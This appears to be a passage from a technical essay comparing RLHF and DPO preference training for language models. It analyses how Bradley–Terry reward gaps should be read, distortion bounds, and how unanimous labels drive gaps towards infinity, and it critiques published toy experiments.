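An adequate reward model scores the long answer 4.60 higher on the first prompt and 1.39 lower on each of the others. RLHF then trains the policy to maximize average reward minus the penalty, so the result depends on the average gap, which is 0.61 in favour of the long answer. At β = 1, the RLHF policy gives the long answer 65% of the time. DPO has to fit all the comparisons with a single gap, so its result depends on the average share of people choosing the long answer, which is 46%. At β = 1, the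 DPO policy gives the long answer at that same rate. At β = 0.1, the RLHF policy gives the long answer 99.8% of the time and the DPO policy gives it 19% of the time.

If the reward model can't distinguish the prompts either, it also learns a single gap from the 46% share, and RLHF produces the same policy as DPO. If only the reward model can't distinguish them, DPO gets every prompt right, but RLHF still treats them all alike.

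RLHF has the better policy by Shi and colleagues' measure when only the policy is limited. But across the three prompts, 54% of choices favour the short answer, so DPO would come out ahead if every choice counted equally. The measure favours RLHF because it weights choices by reward gaps, which gives a 99% majority 3.3 times the weight of an 80% one. This result is justified only if reward gaps are the right weights.

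During training, developers can also collect new comparisons between responses that the current policy generates. Shi and colleagues find that this online form of DPO can outperform both ordinary RLHF and ordinary DPO when the policy and the reward model are limited in the same way. If only the policy is limited, online DPO can still fall short of RLHF.

### When limited data pull them apart

Even with adequate models, the two methods can need different numbers of comparisons. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which a response has two tokens and the reward for the first depends on only k of its d features. After n comparisons, the error of a reward model that favours sparse solutions is at most on the order of √(k log d / n), ignoring smaller factors, while the policy's error is at least on the order of d/n. If five of 1,000 features matter, k log d is only about 35, compared with a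 d of 1,000. The policy needs more data because the probability of the first token also depends on the rewards of the tokens that may follow, which makes a simple reward complicated to represent. The advantage depends on the reward being sparse and on a training method that favours sparse solutions, and ordinary reward modelling doesn't explicitly favour them.

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), an earlier comparison, finds that β also affects the errors. For simple linear models, the error from limited data is on the order of √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO, where d_R and d_P are the numbers of parameters in the reward model and the policy. Cutting β from 1 to 0.1 makes DPO's error term ten times larger.

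Shi and colleagues also tested their theory on GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters, with an existing reward model as the ground truth. They trained separate reward models and DPO policies on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. The reward models did better than the policies' implicit rewards, particularly when data were scarce. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they could only run small models.

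Imperfect optimization can reverse the ranking. In one of Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, GPT-2-large had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. The two methods have the same objective, so PPO must have stopped short of the optimum. Later work cited by Shi and colleagues found that PPO could consistently beat DPO on benchmarks when it was trained with large batches, normalized reward signals and a reference model updated during training.

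## What a Bradley–Terry gap measures

When the Bradley–Terry model fits, RLHF and DPO both set the reward gap between two responses to the log-odds that people choose one over the other. Whether that gap should decide how often a model gives each response depends on what the log-odds measure.

Leaving out "please" is a trivial discourtesy, but if 99% of people prefer a reply with it to the same reply without it, the gap is 4.60. On another prompt, one reply helps the user do something that most people consider a grave wrong and the rest don't consider wrong at all. If 60% of people reject that reply, the gap is only 0.41. When the reference model gives both replies to each prompt equally often and β is 1, the optimal policy leaves out "please" 1% of the time and helps with the grave wrong 40% of the time. With β at 0.1, it still helps in 1.7% of replies, but leaves out "please" in only about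 one in 10²⁰. If a limited policy has to trade one prompt off against the other, the discourtesy counts 11 times as much as the grave wrong.

### Agreement, reliability and strength

A large gap might reflect agreement (many people prefer the same response), reliability (one person would make the same choice again) or strength of preference (people think one response is much better).

Pooled comparisons can't distinguish disagreement between labellers from mistakes by individual labellers. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which is the rate expected if 84% of choices on every pair went to the same response. That split could arise because 16% of labellers firmly prefer the other response, or because all labellers prefer the same response but each picks the other by mistake 16% of the time. The fitted gap is 1.6 in both cases. Asking the same labeller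 twice would distinguish them, because labellers with firm preferences would always repeat their choice, while error-prone labellers would repeat it only 72.6% of the time.

How strongly labellers prefer an answer can differ from how many of them choose it and how consistently they do so. If two answers are identical except that one lacks its final full stop, nearly everyone will pick the complete one and would do so again, but hardly anyone would mind getting the other. If two long pieces of medical advice differ in a dosage, and one dosage is dangerous, labellers would care a great deal if they noticed, but their choices will split almost evenly if most of them overlook it.

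Developers can defend measuring agreement, since a company that serves everybody has reason to act most firmly where nobody objects. But the RLHF objective averages scores over responses, as one would average benefits, and it isn't clear why anyone should average log-odds of consensus that way.

### The case for reading gaps as strengths

The best argument that gaps measure strength comes from random-utility models. Suppose each response has a utility u(y), and a labeller perceives this utility with some error ε(y). The labeller picks whichever response seems better at the time, so they pick y₁ when ε(y₂) − ε(y₁) is less than u(y₁) − u(y₂). If the difference between the errors follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal) with spread s, then

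p = σ((u(y₁) − u(y₂))/s).

The Bradley–Terry gap is the utility difference between two responses divided by the noise scale s, so it measures strength of preference in units of noise. If s is 2, a utility difference of 3 gives a gap of 1.5, and people choose the better response 82% of the time. If s is the same for every pair, the gaps are proportional to the strengths of preference. People choose the worse response more often when the two are close in utility, so the error rate measures how close they are.

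Sun and colleagues describe a version of this model for pooled labels. Each response has one fixed utility, and each labeller adds a personal bias to it. The labeller always picks the response with the higher total, so all the randomness comes from which labeller gets the pair.

Psychologists have long used the same idea to measure sensations. They treat two differences as equal if people notice them equally often, unless people always or never notice them. For example, if people judge B heavier than A as often as they judge C heavier than B, the two steps in perceived weight are the same size. The exception is needed because a difference that people always notice could be any size above some minimum.

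The rule is often called the Fullerton–Cattell law. In *The Psychophysics of Movement*, a summary of their 1892 monograph, Cattell and Fullerton object to the older method of asking observers for a just noticeable difference, because it has no objective criterion. Counting how often people judge correctly provides one. Tracing the rule back to Fechner, who founded psychophysics, would be risky, since Dzhafarov and Colonius point out that neither of his derivations of his law of sensation uses just noticeable differences.

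*Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (Debreu, 1958) gives three conditions under which a person's choice probabilities determine a cardinal utility. Write p(a, b) for the probability of picking *a* over *b*. First, the person always picks one of the two, so p(a, b) + p(b, a) = 1. Second, p(a, b) ≤ p(c, d) must imply p(a, c) ≤ p(b, d). For example, if the person picks *a* over *b* 80% of the time and *c* over *d* 80% of the time, they must pick *a* over *c* exactly as often as *b* over *d*. Third, if the person picks one option over *a* with probability q and another over *a* with probability r, then for every probability between q and r, there must be an option they pick over *a* with exactly that probability.

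Under these conditions there is a utility function u for which p(a, b) ≤ p(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≤ u(c) − u(d). Only its zero and unit are arbitrary, so u is an interval scale. Debreu doesn't need to assume a logistic curve, because there are enough intermediate options to fix the relative sizes of utility differences. With only three responses, where A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the conditions imply only that the step from B to A is larger than the step from C to B. It could be twice or fifty times as large. The Bradley–Terry model assumes a logistic curve, which makes it 5.4 times as large.

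Debreu's theorem constructs a scale on which equal choice probabilities correspond to equal differences, but it doesn't establish that those differences are strengths of preference. For that, one must still argue that the person would regard the differences as equal. The older psychophysics has the same weakness because, as Thurstone observes in *Psychophysical Analysis*, it assumes by definition that just noticeable differences are equal.

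How we interpret reward gaps matters even when the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose scores are 0, log 9 and log 2. Suppose a constraint requires the policy to give the first response twice as often as the second. The policy can then mix those two, for an average reward of 0.73, or always give the third, for 0.69. Yet people prefer the third response to the mixture in 50.5% of comparisons. If gaps measure strength of preference, the mixture's occasional large wins justify choosing it. But if they only summarize how often people choose each response, it is hard to see why the policy that loses more often should count as better.

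### Unequal noise

The argument from random utility requires s to be the same for every pair. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927) showed that when s varies, equal preference rates can correspond to unequal differences. If several hundred people judge three specimens of handwriting, A, B and C, the spread of their opinions might be 1.5 times as large for B as for A, and 1.5 times as large for C as for B. Suppose B's average is one of A's spreads above A's average, and C's average is one of B's spreads above B's. Then 71% prefer B to A and 71% prefer C to B, although the difference between B and C is 1.5 times the difference between A and B.

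Equal differences in average quality can also produce unequal percentages. In Thurstone's other example, B and C are equally good on average and both better than A, but opinions of C vary much more. B might beat A 90% or 95% of the time, while C beats it only 70% or 80%. Thurstone thought one could probably assume that opinions vary equally for every item when people lift weights that look identical, but hardly when they judge English compositions, a task close to what RLHF labellers do.

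Noise that varies from prompt to prompt has the same effect as varying β. Doubling s for one prompt halves its reward gaps, which is equivalent to doubling β for that prompt. With β at 1, a utility difference of 1 multiplies the reference model's odds by 7.4 on an easily judged prompt where s is 0.5, but by only 1.6 on a difficult one where s is 2.

As comparisons accumulate, the developer becomes less uncertain about which response is better, but s doesn't shrink. After a million comparisons with a 62% majority, there is practically no doubt which response people prefer on the whole, yet the gap is still only 0.5. A small gap from noisy labels therefore doesn't by itself justify caution about which response is better.

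Noise also tends to be smaller when the two responses are alike. If two answers differ only in a final full stop, a labeller who misjudges one will misjudge the other in the same way. The errors cancel, so the tiny difference in utility decides almost every choice. A large gap between such similar responses is therefore weak evidence of a strong preference, which is one reason to compare gaps with direct evidence of preference strength, such as how much people would pay for the better response.

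The gap also depends on the assumed shape of the noise. Sun and colleagues describe an alternative in which the difference between labellers' errors is Gaussian, so p comes from the cumulative normal curve instead of σ. The table gives the gaps under both assumptions, with the Gaussian gaps rescaled so that the two agree at p = 75%.

| Share preferring the better response | Gap with logistic noise | Gap with Gaussian noise |
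|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.09 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.79 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 5.03 |

It would take a lot of data to tell whether preference noise is logistic or Gaussian. If 75% prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, logistic noise implies that 90% prefer A to C, and Gaussian noise implies 91%. But if the two models are scaled to give the same reward gap for a 75% majority, they give different gaps for a 99% majority, and at β = 0.1 that difference changes the policy's odds by a factor of about 3,000.

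### Different people, different utilities

In Sun and colleagues' version of the model, labellers can disagree, as long as the differences between their biases follow the same logistic distribution for every pair. The gap then measures the average difference in utility relative to how much people vary. The discourtesy and the grave wrong don't meet this condition. Suppose people rate the badness of the discourtesy at 0.46 on average, with a spread of 0.1. They rate the wrong at 4.1 on average, but with a spread of 10, because some find it appalling and others see nothing wrong. Dividing each average by its spread gives gaps of 4.6 and 0.41. The wrong is about nine times as bad on average, but its gap is about one-eleventh as large.

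This calculation puts everybody's utilities on a common scale. That is contentious, and choices between two responses can't establish such a scale. A sceptic can fairly reply that there is no fact about how bad the wrong is on average, but in that case the gap can't measure an average strength of preference either.

When people disagree, there can also be no scores that fit their combined preferences. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people, each with a consistent ranking. One ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

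### One comparison per response

Even with constant noise and shared utilities, one comparison per response is far too few to estimate each score separately. Sun and colleagues note that estimating scores for N responses takes at least on the order of N log N random comparisons. Reward-model datasets typically have N/2. For 100,000 responses, N/2 is 50,000 comparisons, while N log N is about 1.2 million.

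Reward models instead predict scores from features of the text. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained this way eventually predicts the choice probabilities accurately if the true reward varies smoothly with the features, so developers don't strictly need repeated comparisons of the same pair. However, the guaranteed rate of improvement is very slow when there are many features, as there are in the numerical representations that language models use.

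Until then, the network has to fit a single gap to pairs that look alike. If half of those pairs have a 99% majority and the other half split evenly, the fitted gap is 1.07, less than half the average of their true gaps.

### What fitting recovers

The scores that come out of training are well defined even if the argument from random utility fails, and two recent papers work out what they are. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the records instead of assuming that scores exist. For a given prompt, let P(y, y′) be how often the data contain a record in which y beat y′. They prove that Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the choice probabilities exactly when some positive function h satisfies

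P(y, y′)/P(y′, y) = h(y)/h(y′)

for every pair in the data. The score is then log h(y), up to a constant.

Bradley–Terry requires more than the absence of circular preferences. If 80% of people prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, the odds are 4 to 1 each time, so the odds of A over C have to be 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the actual figure is 85%, the majority preferences still give the order A, B, C, but no scores fit all three percentages.

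The condition holds whenever the winning and losing responses to a prompt are drawn independently from two distributions, p₊ for winners and p₋ for losers. Pukdee and colleagues show that the score is then log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)), the log of how many times more common the response is among winners than among losers. They also prove a converse, that any choice probabilities that fit the model can be reproduced by some dataset built this way.

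Developers sometimes build such datasets deliberately, taking every winner from a strong model and every loser from a weak one. Suppose the strong model gives response A 8% of the time and the weak model gives it 2% of the time, while both give B 3% of the time. A's score is log 4 and B's is 0. The gap is 1.39, the same as if 80% of people preferred A to B, though no one has compared the two. Here the gap measures how much more characteristic A is of the strong model than B is. If the weak model is also the reference model, DPO with β = 1 reproduces the strong model. With β = 0.1, DPO exaggerates the difference between the models and produces a policy that gives A about 700,000 times as often as B.

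When no scores match the actual choice probabilities exactly, training finds the scores that come closest. Pukdee and colleagues show that the logistic loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of KL divergences, one for each pair. Each divergence measures how far the model's predicted choice probability is from the actual one. Each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data, so the fit is most accurate for the pairs that labellers compare most.

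The order of the scores can even depend on which pairs labellers compare. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer A to C and 90% prefer B to C. These preferences contain no cycle, and A beats both B and C. The table gives the Bradley–Terry gaps for three datasets, each with unlimited comparisons from the same people.

| Pairs in the data | A minus B | A minus C | B minus C |
|---|---|---|---|
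| Actual log-odds | 0.41 | 0.85 | 2.20 |
| Almost no comparisons of B with C | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| All pairs equally common | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Almost no comparisons of A with B | −1.35 | 0.85 | 2.20 |

Most people prefer A to B, but B beats C more often than A does, so B scores higher if labellers mostly compare the two with C. With β at 1 and a reference model that produces each response equally often, a policy trained on those comparisons produces A about a quarter as often as B, while one trained on another dataset produces A 1.5 times as often as B.

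Munos and colleagues explain why. When both responses in a pair come from the same distribution, the fitted scores reproduce each response's average win rate against that distribution. With all pairs equally common, A wins 60% and 70% of its comparisons and B wins 40% and 90%. Both average 65%, so they get the same score. Munos and colleagues prove that whenever the Bradley–Terry model can't match the choice probabilities, some other distribution over the same responses leads to different gaps. (They state this for the gap between the two responses that the model gets wrong, but their proof only establishes that at least one gap changes.)

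A developer who collects new comparisons as the policy improves can change the reward gaps between old responses even if nobody's preferences change. Munos and colleagues propose instead training a preference model that takes two responses together and predicts the probability that people choose one over the other. Its target for A against B doesn't depend on how often people compare either of them with C.

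### What users lose on average

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much average utility a method can lose when users differ. They assume that each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and picks x over y with probability σ(k(u(x) − u(y))). The constant k sets how reliably users choose the response they prefer. The paper writes it as β, but it isn't the weight on the KL penalty. If a user picks a response with utility 0 over one with utility 1 1% of the time, k is log 99, or about 4.60.

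A method's distortion is the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces. Gölz and colleagues take the worst case over all populations, reference models and KL limits, assuming unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users might get only half the utility they could have had.

They show that some loss is unavoidable. Suppose that k = 4.60 and that 19% of users value A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining 81% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. A's average utility is 0.19, and each other response's is 0.08. But A wins half of its comparisons with each of the others, so all the Bradley–Terry gaps are zero. This happens because the minority nearly always picks A, while the majority picks against it only 61% of the time. The minority's preference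 is ten times as strong, but it moves the choice probability only about four times as far from 50%.

If each user makes only one comparison, the data are the same whichever response the minority likes best, so no method can do better than guess. Several comparisons from each user could in principle reveal who belongs to the minority. Even then, the bound applies to any method that rarely picks a response that loses a majority vote against every other response, and Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF is such a method.

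"Distortion of AI Alignment" compares RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues built on preference models. NLHF looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy within the KL limit. In the paper's setting, DPO is equivalent to RLHF. The table gives the distortion for large k.

| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
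| Any method, one comparison per user | At least about k/2 | At least about k/2 |
| NLHF | About k/2 | About k/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about k, at most on the order of k² | At least exponential in k |

At k = 4.60, NLHF's distortion is at most 2.34, so users get at least 43% of the achievable average utility. At the same k, RLHF's distortion without a KL limit is at most 5.5. If labellers see some combinations of responses more often than independent sampling would produce, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound for any k.

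RLHF does worse with a KL limit because the limit can make the result depend on the scores of responses that labellers rarely compared with each other. At k = 4.60, suppose 96% of users value C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0, while 4% value B at 1 and the others at 0. If labellers compare A and B almost only with C, B beats C 4.9% of the time and A beats C 4.6% of the time, so B gets a slightly higher score. Suppose also that the reference model almost never gives C and gives A and B equally often, and that the KL limit is log 2. The policy can't give C often enough to matter, but it can move nearly all its probability to either A or B, and RLHF moves it to B. A's average utility is about five times B's, and 70% of users would choose A over B.

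These are worst cases, and the example depends on most comparisons including a response that the reference model almost never gives. Gölz and colleagues don't know how bad RLHF's distortion can get when the compared responses come from the reference model. They also have to assume a common scale for everyone's utilities, with a meaningful zero, which comparisons can't provide. Adding 1 to every user's utility for every answer wouldn't change their choices, but it would raise the averages from 0.19 and 0.08 to 1.19 and 1.08, and reduce the loss from more than half to about 9%.

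## Near-unanimous comparisons and unbounded gaps

When everyone prefers one response to another, the log-odds of the choice are infinite, so the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite reward gap between the two. Azar and colleagues argue that the KL penalty then has no effect, and that this can easily happen in practice because a pair with only a few labels often looks unanimous even when people's preferences are not.

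### The ΨPO objective

Their argument starts from a general objective, Ψ-preference optimization (ΨPO). Suppose the policy produces a response y, and a rival response y′ comes from μ, the distribution that supplied the responses people compared. ΨPO maximizes

(average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where p(y ≻ y′) is the probability that a labeller prefers y to y′, and Ψ (the Greek letter psi) is any function that never decreases as this probability rises.

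This is the RLHF objective with the reward set to the average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) over the rivals y′, so the optimal policy has the usual exponential form.

Ψ sets how much each extra percentage point of preference adds to the reward. If Ψ(p) = p, the reward is the response's average win rate, and a rise from 50% to 60% adds as much as a rise from 89% to 99%. Azar and colleagues recommend this choice and call the resulting method identity preference optimization (IPO).

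If Ψ(p) is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model fits, Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) equals r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ gives r(y) minus a constant, which doesn't affect the policy, so ΨPO with log-odds has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO. If the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit, a response's average log-odds can differ from its fitted score, and the equivalence no longer holds.

### From unanimity to a probability of zero

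Given the equivalence, RLHF and DPO reward a response for its average log-odds of being preferred, and log-odds have no upper limit. If everyone prefers y to y′, then σ(r(y) − r(y′)) must equal 1, which requires an infinite reward gap. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of y′ against y by exp(−gap/β), and with an infinite gap this factor is zero for every β. The policy therefore never produces y′, even if the reference model produces it 99% of the time.

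This conclusion holds only if p is exactly 1. If 99.9999% of people prefer y, the gap is 13.8, and a β of 10 multiplies the odds in y's favour by only about 4. For any majority short of unanimity, a large enough β keeps the policy near the reference model.

Hu, He and Wipf (2024) describe the same contrast in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*. If every choice probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, DPO's optimum approaches the reference model as β grows and approaches a policy that always gives the best response as β shrinks to zero. If each prompt has two responses and one label, the loss has the same minimizers at every β, and they don't depend on the reference model. They show that this is also true of DPO variants that replace the KL penalty with a related divergence, so changing the divergence alone doesn't solve the problem.

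If everybody prefers a response that gets a date right to one that gets it wrong, it is plausible that the policy has no reason to give the wrong one. This is less plausible when the two responses differ only in a final full stop, or when "everybody" is one labeller.

### Large majorities

Majorities just short of unanimity also have a large influence. The slope of the log-odds is 1/(p(1−p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5, about 101 at p = 0.99 and about 1,001 at p = 0.999. Raising the share who prefer a response from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the gap, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.33%. With β at 0.1, either change multiplies the policy's odds by 58.

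Azar and colleagues say this equal incentive may be undesirable, and it is also hard to estimate when preferences are nearly unanimous. With about 100 labels, the difference between 50% and 60% is twice the standard error of the observed share. The difference between 99% and 99.33% reaches that ratio only with about 3,600 labels.

A larger β doesn't solve this, because the same β applies to every pair. Keeping a 99.99% majority from multiplying the policy's odds by more than 10 takes a β of 4, but then a 60% majority multiplies the odds by only 1.1. A smaller β would give the 60% majority more effect, but it would also let the 99.99% majority exceed the limit of 10.

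### One label per pair

In real datasets the choice probability is an estimate, and with few labels the estimate is often 0 or 1. Suppose 80% of people prefer B to A, and the developers ask one person. Whichever response that person chooses, its observed share is 100%. The best fit to that label rules out the other response, which one time in five is B, the response that most people prefer.

More labels help, but slowly if the majority is large. The table gives the chance that all the labels on a pair agree.

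| Labels on the pair | True share 80% | True share 95% | True share 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 52% | 86% | 97% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% | 90% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 0.6% | 37% |

Most datasets are near the top of this table. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason DPO tends to assign rewards that grow towards infinity.

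### When finite scores exist

Even when the vote on one pair is unanimous, other comparisons can keep the gap between the two scores finite. The comparisons can be drawn as arrows, each from winner to loser. Finite Bradley–Terry scores that minimize the loss exist if and only if every response can be reached from every other by following the arrows. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) credits this condition to Ford (1957), and *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) traces it to Zermelo (1929) as well.

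To see why the condition is necessary, suppose no path leads from one group of responses to another. Then the responses can be split into two sets, one of which won every comparison with the other. Adding 1 to every score in the winning set widens every gap between the sets in the right direction and leaves the gaps within each set unchanged, so the loss falls. Each further addition lowers the loss again, so no finite scores minimize it.

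The condition is sufficient because each win limits how far the loser's score can exceed the winner's. If A beat B in one record but B has the higher score, the loss on that record is at least the difference between their scores. Giving every response the same score produces a total loss of 0.69 times the number of records. The scores that minimize the loss can't have a higher total, so B's lead over A can't exceed that total either. A chain of wins limits the last response's lead over the first in the same way, so if chains run in both directions between every pair of responses, every gap is finite.

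For example, suppose everyone prefers A to B, but B sometimes beats C and C sometimes beats A. The comparisons with C keep the reward gap between A and B finite, even though A always beats B.

Preference data for language models rarely contain such chains. A prompt with two responses and one label has a single arrow, so no chain leads from the loser back to the winner. InstructGPT's contractors ranked up to nine responses to a prompt, but splitting one person's ranking into pairs produces arrows that all point down the ranking. The top response never loses, so its score has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* notes that the condition can be checked only after all the results have been collected. It also discusses sufficient conditions for satisfying it with high probability, which require many comparisons and true scores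 that aren't too far apart.

### How quickly a gap grows

Training never reaches an infinite gap, so it matters how quickly the gap grows. Take one pair with one label, and let u be the log of the factor by which DPO has multiplied the policy's odds of the winner against the loser. The implicit reward gap is g = βu, and the loss is log(1 + exp(−g)). Under gradient descent with small steps, u rises at a rate of β/(1 + exp(g)), so g rises at a rate of β²/(1 + exp(g)). If t is the number of steps times the learning rate, this gives

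g + exp(g) − 1 = β²t.

Once the gap g is large, exp(g) is much bigger than g, so g is roughly log(β²t). The gradient shrinks as the gap widens, so training ten times as long adds only about 2.3 to the gap.

The table gives the probability that the policy still assigns to the loser, if the reference model gives both responses half the time.

| Steps × learning rate | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
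| 10 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.001 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 100,000 | 0.17 | 0.00001 | 1 × 10⁻³⁰ |

All three columns approach zero, as the critique predicts, but at very different rates. The loser's odds fall roughly as (β²t)^(−1/β), so at β = 10 the loser still has a sixth of the probability after 100,000 units of training. Unanimity therefore cancels the KL penalty at the optimum, but β still has a large effect in a training run of fixed length.

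The logarithmic rate applies to plain gradient descent, but language models are usually trained with Adam or a similar optimizer, which divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. This offsets much of the gradient's shrinkage, so gaps can grow considerably faster.

### The three-response experiments

Azar and colleagues tested their argument on toy problems with three responses, a, b and c. The policy had one adjustable number per response. They trained it for 18,000 steps with Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, drawing nine records at a time with replacement, and repeated each run with ten random seeds.

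In the first experiment, the dataset contains one comparison for each pair, in which a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c. The paper reports that DPO converged to always producing a at every β tested, while IPO stayed closer to the reference model when β was large. The confidence intervals were too narrow to see easily in the plots. Ford's condition predicts the DPO result because a never loses.

Three pairs with one label each can come out in eight ways. Six of these produce a consistent ranking, like the one in the experiment. The other two produce a cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. DPO stays near the reference model only when the labels form a cycle, which satisfies Ford's condition and makes the reference model DPO's best policy.

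The second experiment is meant to show that DPO excludes any response that never wins. In the dataset as printed, a beats b in one record and b beats a in the other. Azar and colleagues report that DPO ignored the reference model whatever the value of β, while IPO reduced the probability of the unobserved response only gradually.

This result doesn't follow from the dataset as printed. Let h be the log of the policy's odds of a against b, relative to the reference model's odds. DPO's total loss on the two records is

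−log σ(βh) − log σ(−βh),

which is lowest when h is zero. The probability of c doesn't appear in it. Any policy that gives a and b in the reference model's proportions minimizes the loss, whether it gives c never or almost always. The gradient on c's own number is zero, so a policy that starts from a uniform reference model should keep giving c about a third of the time. IPO's loss depends on the same h, so IPO shouldn't push c down either.

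The October 2023 preprint by Azar and colleagues contains the same two records, so the mismatch predates publication. A missing third record in which b beats c could explain it. That would fit the statement that nobody compared a with c, and DPO would then exclude c at every β. But the paper describes the dataset as two observed preferences, so this is a guess.

The general claim holds for a response that has lost at least once and never won. But the loss doesn't constrain the probability of a response that appears in no comparison. Azar and colleagues give an example in an appendix, where their IPO loss has infinitely many minimizers because a third response is never compared. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) uses the same gap in coverage to show that a policy can minimize the IPO loss and still have an unbounded KL divergence from the reference model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum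 Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that DPO and IPO control the ratio between two responses' probabilities, but not how far each probability moves from the reference model's.

### The four-response experiment

The published version adds a test with four responses. The table gives the probability that each row's response beats each column's, followed by three calculated measures of the row response's quality. The averages assume that rivals are drawn uniformly from all four responses, and the fitted scores assume that every pair is equally common in the data.

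| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ | Average win rate | Average log-odds | Fitted Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.02 |
| y₂ | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.38 | −1.15 | −0.54 |
| y₃ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.44 | −0.27 | −0.28 |
| y₄ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Azar and colleagues report that with β at 0.1 and a uniform reference model, IPO picks y₄ and DPO picks y₁. They attribute DPO's choice to y₁'s 99% win rate against y₂, which skews the result heavily in y₁'s favour.

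The printed numbers don't support this. Response y₄ has both the highest average log-odds and the highest average win rate. ΨPO with log-odds would produce y₄ about 90% of the time. DPO fits Bradley–Terry scores, and the fitted gap between y₄ and y₁ is 0.85, so DPO's best policy produces y₄ about 5,000 times as often as y₁.

If more than 99.6% of people preferred y₁ to y₂, instead of 99%, y₁ would have the highest average log-odds. DPO wouldn't pick y₁ even if the preference were unanimous, because when every pair is equally common, its fitted scores rank responses by average win rate, and y₁'s can't exceed 0.5. The gap between the fitted scores of y₁ and y₂ would also stay finite, because y₂ sometimes beats y₃ and y₃ sometimes beats y₁. In the fit to the printed table, that gap is only 0.52, which corresponds to 63% of people preferring y₁ to y₂, although 99% do.

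DPO could pick y₁ if labellers compared it mostly with y₂, but the paper doesn't describe such a dataset. The preprint doesn't include the experiment, so there is no earlier version to check it against.

The mismatch limits where the critique applies. One lopsided pair can dominate an average of log-odds, but it needn't dominate the scores that RLHF and DPO fit if other comparisons contradict it. The critique applies fully when no other comparison contradicts the pair, such as when a prompt has two responses and one label.

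### Why trained gaps may stay finite

Azar and colleagues suggest why RLHF might be less affected than DPO. When the observed shares are all 0 or 1, the best-fitting reward gaps are infinite, but in practice reward models underfit and their gaps stay finite. Developers have also found it important to regularize the reward model, which shrinks the gaps further. RLHF then trains the policy on these finite gaps, so β works as intended. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

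The reply explains why raising β can still pull an RLHF policy back towards the reference model, but it doesn't show that the policy will be close to it. Even if the reward model stops at a finite gap of 4.6, a β of 0.1 makes the policy's odds about 10²⁰ times the reference model's.

Developers can also build the limit into the reward model's loss instead of relying on underfitting. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) train a reward model to output a distribution over the choice probability p, with a loss that penalizes departures from a uniform prior. They prove that the loss on a record has a single minimum, at a finite gap. Without the penalty, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, even though one label is weak evidence about how many people would agree. The minimum is at a predicted probability of 2/3 (a gap of 0.69)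 if the penalty has a weight of 1, and at 92% (a gap of 2.4) if the weight is 0.1.

Early stopping is another reply, and Azar and colleagues accept that it helps. The gap after a fixed number of steps is finite and depends on β, as the table of training times shows. But early stopping weakens the original case for DPO, that it reaches the same optimum as RLHF. Hu and colleagues prove that the two methods can have different solutions when training is under a constraint that limits which policies it can reach, and they count early stopping and weight decay as such constraints. In a three-response test, they added the same weight-decay penalty to both objectives. The two policies matched when the penalty was zero and moved further apart as it grew. They don't dispute that DPO works in practice, but conclude that its success can't simply be credited to its equivalence with RLHF.

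The strongest reply is that similar pairs limit one another's gaps, because one network scores them all. This is easier to assess if the Bradley-Terry model is treated as a special case of logistic regression, as Butler and Whelan do in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, finite maximum-likelihood weights exist unless some set of weights ranks every recorded comparison correctly, or ties some and ranks the rest correctly. Two similar pairs with conflicting labels can rule out such a set of weights, even if every pair has only one label.

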